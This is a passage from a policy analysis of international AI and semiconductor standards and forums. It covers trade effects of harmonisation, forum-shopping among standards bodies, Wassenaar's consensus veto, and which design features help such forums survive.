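Three things limit what the study can show about AI and chips. More than 62% of the increase came from trade between European countries, where national bodies have to withdraw standards that conflict with a European one. An event in the study could also be a new standard that had no rival, so the effect does not come purely from removing conflicts. The data cover goods, so they are more useful for chips than for AI services, and about an eighth of the increase was in electronics, information technology and telecommunications.

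Countries outside an agreement can lose from it. Chen and Mattoo, cited by Schmidt and Steingress, found that harmonisation and mutual recognition agreements in Europe increased trade among participants but could reduce exports from excluded countries. *Help or Hindrance*, a study of African textile and clothing exports, finds that EU standards that differed from ISO's reduced these exports, while those that matched ISO's were less restrictive. A Pax Silica standard could similarly reduce exports from Chinese suppliers, as some of its supporters would want, but also from the many countries in neither coalition.

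### Choosing a standards body

A company with a new technology can often choose which organisation to ask for approval. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice. A friendly organisation is more likely to approve the technology, but users have less reason to trust its approval.

In a simple numerical version of the model, users know that a technology has a drawback worth −2 to them. It also has a hidden quality, equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, which the standards body can discover. The sponsor earns 4 if users adopt the technology. The body multiplies the sponsor's profit by a weight that measures how friendly it is to the sponsor, adds the users' benefit, and approves the technology if the total is at least zero.

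| Weight on the sponsor's profit | Lowest hidden quality it approves | Chance of approval | Users' average benefit after approval | Do users adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40% | 4 | Yes |
| 1 | −2 | 60% | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | −6 | 80% | 0 | Just |
| 3 | −10 | 100% | −2 | No |

The sponsor chooses a weight of 2, the friendliest body whose approval users still trust. If the known drawback were −6, users would adopt only after approval by a body with a weight of 1 or less, and the chance of approval would fall to 40%. Sponsors of weaker technologies therefore choose tougher bodies. In the full model, they also make larger concessions, such as cheaper patent licences.

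Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested these predictions on nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies friendlier to sponsors did demand fewer concessions from them, and the relationship was stronger in fields with many bodies to choose from. This is a correlation among privately run bodies, and the study deliberately excluded standards chosen by governments.

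The model fits agent protocols fairly well, because Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation as a concession to the companies it wanted as users. It fits the AI Act poorly, because only the Commission can decide which European bodies to ask for a harmonised standard. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has more choice because it can look for a lenient auditor, though customers may then trust the certificate less.

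Quick agreement is also harder to interpret when companies can choose which standards body to join. As Simcoe points out, conflict within each body may be mild if companies with competing technologies join different ones. Two coalitions could each reach consensus quickly while the split between their standards remained.

### Why counting rulebooks can mislead

The number of documents is a poor measure of fragmentation. Every member of CEN and CENELEC has to adopt EN 18286, so it could appear 34 times in a list of national standards even though companies follow one text. In the database Schmidt and Steingress used for their study, almost half of the more than one million standards are harmonised.

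Tools that map AI governance have a similar problem because they count different things. Natorski compares several. One sorts initiatives by who takes part, and another by whether they are binding, public or military. A third has separate categories for contracts, standards, international agreements and domestic laws that apply abroad. Maas and Villalobos mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions, but proposals impose no duties.

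Counting shared principles can make rules look more alike than they are. Natorski cites a 2019 comparison in which Jobin and colleagues found that ethics guidelines interpreted and applied five principles, including transparency and privacy, in substantially different ways. Giardini and Fritz's comparison of individual requirements is more useful to a company, though it doesn't measure how much work each requirement takes.

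Companies can end up worse off even when the number of rulebooks falls. Suppose three countries share 30 requirements and each adds 10 of its own. A company that sells in all three has to meet 30 + 3 × 10 = 60 requirements. If the countries merged their rulebooks into one and kept every requirement, that company would still have to meet 60, and a small firm that sells in only one country would go from 40 to 60. Counting the separate products, tests and reports that each company needs would be more informative than counting rulebooks.

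### When several rulebooks are useful

Some differences between rulebooks may be worth their cost. In the trade data, harmonising a standard was worth about as much as a very small tariff cut, and a local rule that prevented serious harm could easily be worth more. But small costs add up when a company faces hundreds of rules, and the data cover voluntary standards rather than laws.

Supporters of multiple rulebooks argue that governments can learn from one another's experiments. This works only if the results are comparable and governments are willing to copy the better rule. For example, California and the EU have different deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but they can't learn much from the difference unless they define an incident the same way.

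Technical bodies can also experiment without endorsing rival standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force first published one set of changes for managing network congestion as an experimental document, and later published the ideas as a proposed standard. AI institutes could likewise publish new tests for agents as experimental while nobody knows which work best.

The argument from local protection is strongest for laws. People in different countries may disagree about how much risk or unequal treatment to accept, and a common limit would then be wrong for some of them. Schmidt and Steingress cite a model by Parenti and Vannoorenberghe in which countries gain from common standards if their regulatory preferences differ only a little. But disagreement about limits doesn't usually justify separate tests. Two countries could use the same test of bias in loan decisions and set different limits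 on the gap between groups. Language tests are an exception, because a request that is harmful in one place may be harmless in another.

Security can justify separate rulebooks, because a design flaw in a protocol that everyone uses exposes everyone. Different companies can write their own software for the same protocol, which protects against programming mistakes but not against a flaw in the specification. A second protocol would help against such a flaw, but companies that supported both would have two designs to secure.

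A country may also want a standard that a rival can't take away. China's chiplet interface provides this security, but it is expensive if companies have to design two versions of a die. For AI models, governments can get much of the same security more cheaply by using a common format for results while keeping some test questions secret, so that developers can't train for them.

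## Which design features help a forum last?

Common rules can outlast the group that agreed on them. Factories still rely on the 300 mm wafer standards, although I300I, the consortium that promoted them, closed in 1999. A forum can end, keep meeting without producing anything, or keep producing rules that its members use. The table applies these distinctions to six forums.

| Forum | Does it still meet? | Does anyone use what it produced? |
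|---|---|---|
| I300I | Closed in 1999 | Yes, in 300 mm factories |
| Global 450 Consortium | Closed in 2016 | No volume factory does |
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council | No known ministerial meeting since April 2024 | Unclear; its AI glossary is still available |
| World Semiconductor Council | Every year | Yes for measuring water reuse, little for subsidies |
| UCIe consortium | Yes | Yes, though mostly in announced products |
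| AI institute network | Yes | Its members do; no regulator is known to |

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) recommends judging a forum's meetings and output against its own past record. If meetings continue while output falls, the forum is stagnating, and if both fall, it is in decline. A stagnating forum can still be useful because it keeps its legal authority and contacts at low cost, so members can revive it when politics change.

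### What the statistical studies found

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 international organisations created since 1815 and found that 218 (39%) no longer existed, though some of these had merged or had a successor (cited in Debre and Dijkstra, 2020, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*). In *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identified outside shocks as a leading reason organisations end.

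Debre and Dijkstra studied why some organisations survive such shocks. They drew a sample of 150 from a standard list of 534, covering 1815 to 2014. An organisation counted as alive if it had at least three member states, a full meeting at least every ten years, and a secretariat (a permanent office with staff). By 2014, 89 were still alive and 36 had died. New bodies had replaced another 16, and existing bodies had absorbed nine.

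Secretariat size made the clearest difference. After 1945, organisations with more than 50 staff had about an 89% lower risk of death than smaller ones (e^−2.22 ≈ 0.11), after controls for members' wealth, wars and other factors. Over the whole period from 1815, the risk was about 77% lower (e^−1.46 ≈ 0.23). Only four large organisations in the sample died, among them the League of Nations. Treaty clauses allowing members to withdraw or amend the rules had no significant effect, although negotiators often include them to help an agreement survive.

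These figures may overstate the effect of staff size. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. They classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff, so some large organisations that failed may have been counted as small. Governments may also pay for large secretariats at the organisations they already want to keep. Size doesn't guarantee survival either, since *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815.

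A surviving organisation may achieve very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 organisations that aimed to promote free trade among their members. Gray classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and similar factors predicted. If it met but its members traded less than predicted, it was a "zombie". About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

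Organisations did better when their staff had real authority and worked somewhere attractive. Gray measured attractiveness by the extra pay that the US State Department gives employees for living in a difficult city. In 2007 this was 20% in Lusaka, where the African trade group COMESA has its headquarters, and zero in Gaborone, the base of SADC, a group with many of the same members. However, trade is a rough measure of what officials achieve. Insecurity around a headquarters could also both raise the extra pay and reduce trade, even though Gray controlled for conflict between members.

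The definition of an organisation's death also affects the results. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic group in North Africa, stopped meeting in 1994 and did not meet in full again until 2012. It would count as dead under Debre and Dijkstra's ten-year rule, while Gray classed it as a zombie that came back to life.

### Why chip and AI forums may be different

Most chip and AI forums would not qualify for these samples. Pax Silica has no secretariat, and UCIe's members are companies. WAICO is the closest match because it has a founding agreement and a headquarters in Shanghai, but it is only a few months old.

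Informal groups of governments seem to last without a large staff. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, collected 149 bodies in which at least three states hold repeated high-level meetings without a treaty or a secretariat. They found these bodies "remarkably durable", probably because they are cheap to run and flexible. But the list may make informal bodies look more durable than they are, because a group that met twice and then stopped would leave few records. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge this possible bias towards established groups. They also left out networks of lower-level officials who deal with technical matters, which probably include the AI institute network.

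Company-led groups are stable for a different reason. A company can leave UCIe by not paying its dues, but if it has designed a chip around the specification, it still needs someone to maintain that specification. This need probably protects a successful consortium more than a large staff would, but it doesn't protect one whose specification nobody has used yet.

Debre and Dijkstra found that many organisations were vulnerable in their first 20 to 30 years. Apart from the World Semiconductor Council, nearly all the chip and AI forums that still meet are less than ten years old, so their survival so far is weak evidence that any of their design features helps a forum last.

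### Secretariats, legal form and money

A permanent secretariat can keep a project going when politicians lose interest. The OECD's staff can run the Hiroshima questionnaire whether or not G7 leaders mention it, while Chip 4, which had no known secretariat, has no known meetings after January 2025. But rotating hosts have kept the World Semiconductor Council going without a central office, and its member associations have staff who can do the work. Export control groups have similar arrangements. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, Australia acts as the informal secretariat of one group, while France and Japan are the contact points for two others. A forum seems to need somebody whose job includes arranging the next meeting, but that person can work for a member.

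A binding agreement may help a forum last because leaving it requires a formal decision. The binding Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement survived Trump's return to office, though perhaps only on paper, while the Trade and Technology Council, which had only joint statements, appears to have lapsed. But legal form may not matter much, because the government meeting on semiconductors also relies on a joint statement and has lasted much longer than either.

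Debre and Dijkstra's results suggest a more limited benefit. After 1945, organisations with stronger institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes, had about an 81% lower risk of replacement (e^−1.684 ≈ 0.19), but their risk of death was not significantly lower. Members that have negotiated an elaborate organisation hesitate to build another, but their past effort is no reason to keep an organisation they don't need.

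The evidence on funding is equally mixed. UCIe collects dues from more than 130 members, so it doesn't depend on one large payer. The Global 450 Consortium had far more money and still closed, because high costs give members a reason to reconsider their participation at every stage. The World Semiconductor Council asks its members for little more than staff time and travel.

### Technical tasks and repeated work

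Technical organisations can survive severe political shocks. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, both outlasted two world wars. On a smaller scale, members of the World Semiconductor Council share a formula for water reuse even though their governments disagree about what counts as a subsidy.

The Global 450 Consortium also had a narrow technical task, but it didn't last once TSMC decided that larger wafers would help its rivals. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with a specific task were more likely to end than general-purpose ones, and that the difference grew with age. The result is statistically significant in only one of their models, but it makes sense, because a narrow task can come to an end, as I300I's did, or lose its value. A narrow task therefore helps a forum last mainly when the need for that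 work continues. Postal services will need common rules for as long as countries exchange mail, and a chip interface needs new versions as chips get faster.

Repeated joint work gives members a reason to come back. The AI safety institutes ran three joint tests in less than a year, with each later test building on problems found in the previous one. But the Trade and Technology Council lapsed despite years of joint work on chips and AI terminology.

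The number of members may explain the difference. The institutes could run their July 2025 exercise without the United States, but the Trade and Technology Council had only two members, so either could stop the work by staying away.

### Open and exclusive membership

*Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* reports Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that organisations with large, diverse memberships survived better. UCIe fits this finding, since it has both American and Chinese members and remains active despite the two countries' restrictions on each other's trade. The World Semiconductor Council fits less well because it has only six member associations and set a condition for joining. Its members are diverse, though, so diversity may matter more than numbers.

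A forum can reach agreement more easily when it leaves out rivals. The Australia Group coordinates controls on exports that could help a state make chemical or biological weapons. It is the only one of the four main export control groups without Russia, and SIPRI records that it adopted language strongly condemning the invasion of Ukraine. Chip 4 also left out a rival, China, but this made South Korea more reluctant to take part, and the group still lapsed.

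Some supporters of exclusive groups also want to stop members from joining similar ones, as the State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica would do. The overlap study gives little reason to think this would help a forum survive. Among the 534 organisations it covers, those doing similar work to existing bodies were more likely to survive if they shared members with those bodies. The effect was strongest in organisations dominated by powerful states. The study attributes this to forum-shopping, in which a powerful state keeps several organisations alive so that it can take each issue to the one most likely to give it what it wants.

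If this also applies to AI forums, what helps them last could add to fragmentation. A government that supports three forums so it can choose among them also has a reason to support three sets of rules, and companies would have to keep track of all three.

### Consensus and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In Debre and Dijkstra's study, organisations that used majority voting faced a higher risk of death at first than those that required consensus, but a lower risk later. In one of their models, the effect of majority voting is 4.960 − 1.930 ln(t), where t is the organisation's age in years, and it reaches zero at about 13 years. Of the 60 organisations with majority voting, 12 died, after 15 years on average. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable voting coalitions take time to form.

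SC 42, the international AI standards committee, supports the case for majority voting because it has kept publishing with rivals among its members. The World Semiconductor Council weakens that case because it has lasted far longer while needing rivals' consent. Consensus may even help a forum survive, since no member has to accept a decision it opposes, but what the forum produces then suffers.

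The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls is an example of that cost. It dates from 1996 and has 42 member states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. Members agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include some chips and chipmaking equipment. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. The arrangement has a secretariat of 13 people, so Debre and Dijkstra class it as small.

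Every member has to accept a change to the lists, so any one of the 42 can block it. Even if each were 99% likely to accept a proposal, and decided independently, the proposal would pass only about 66% of the time (0.99⁴² ≈ 0.66). Members can negotiate to improve those odds, but this takes time. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that adding a technology can take up to three years.

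Russia has used its veto in this way. The arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Removing Russia would be difficult because it would not vote for its own expulsion (WorldECR, 2024). It also has no reason to leave, since membership gives it international status and lets it block proposals that could harm its economy or security.

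Some members therefore adopted matching controls on their own. France imposed national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, and the UK added similar restrictions in March. Norway argued that such controls work only if as many countries as possible introduce them, because buyers could otherwise go elsewhere. In September 2024 the United States rewarded alignment with a licence exception, which lets American exporters sell certain technologies to countries with equivalent controls without applying for a licence each time. Eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, have adopted or announced such controls.

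These national controls get around the veto, but they don't replace the forum. SIPRI notes that members discussed controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and 3D printing at Wassenaar before adopting them as national and EU rules. The EU also bases its own lists on those of all four export control groups. Proposals for an alternative body have gained little support. Wassenaar is stagnating if judged by new entries on its lists, but its members still use the old entries and work out new ones there.

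The workaround creates problems for companies because the governments are not required to update their national lists together. The same machine could need a licence in one country and not in another. Majority voting at Wassenaar would not necessarily solve this. A two-thirds rule would let 28 members overrule Russia, but the lists take effect through national law, so an outvoted government could decline to apply the change.

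### Dependence on one government

Chip 4 and the Trade and Technology Council depended heavily on the US government, and both appear to have lapsed after the change of president. By contrast, the AI institute network continued its joint testing without the United States.

Research on treaty organisations also suggests that a forum can survive the loss of its strongest member. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. But when the dominant state in a region leaves, the organisation tends to survive, and many such states later return, often after reforms. This doesn't show that their departure helps, because a dominant state may threaten to leave mainly when the organisation is strong enough to be worth reforming.

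A forum is probably more likely to last if another member can take over the practical work. The UK and Singapore already led joint tests in the AI institute network, so they had the software and staff to continue. Wassenaar has its own small office and has kept functioning, although the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its own staff's travel to meetings in March 2025. Pax Silica would be in a weaker position because the State Department coordinates it and no other member has a comparable role. It has not yet been through a change of US administration.

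### New names and mandates

The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation began in 1948 to coordinate American aid under the Marshall Plan. In the 1950s the aid ran out and members failed to agree on a European free trade area, but they kept meeting. In 1961 they turned the organisation into the OECD, which took on new work such as collecting data and reviewing countries' policies. Gray treats this quiet period before 1961 as an advantage, because regular meetings gave members somewhere to negotiate the new role.

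Central Asian governments relaunched their economic organisation five times in about 20 years, changing its name but not what it did. Gray found that they did not remove their trade barriers.

Parts of an organisation can survive after it formally ends. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, studied 26 major organisations that had closed and found that legal arrangements and assets carried over in 21 cases. Similarly, the technology behind IBM's agent protocol survived when its team moved it to A2A.

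Wassenaar came from a change of mandate. Its predecessor, COCOM, was a Cold War group of Western-aligned states that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their existing restrictions in place until they had one. They also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. The new mandate preserved cooperation on export controls after the original purpose had gone. Russia's membership extended that cooperation to a former target, but it also gave Russia the veto it now uses.

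The AI institute network's change looks more like the OECD's than Central Asia's, though on a much smaller scale. The network published its most detailed guide seven months after dropping "safety" from its name. But its members have defined their common task as measurement, and this narrower mandate could make it harder for them to agree on what to do when a test finds a dangerous model.
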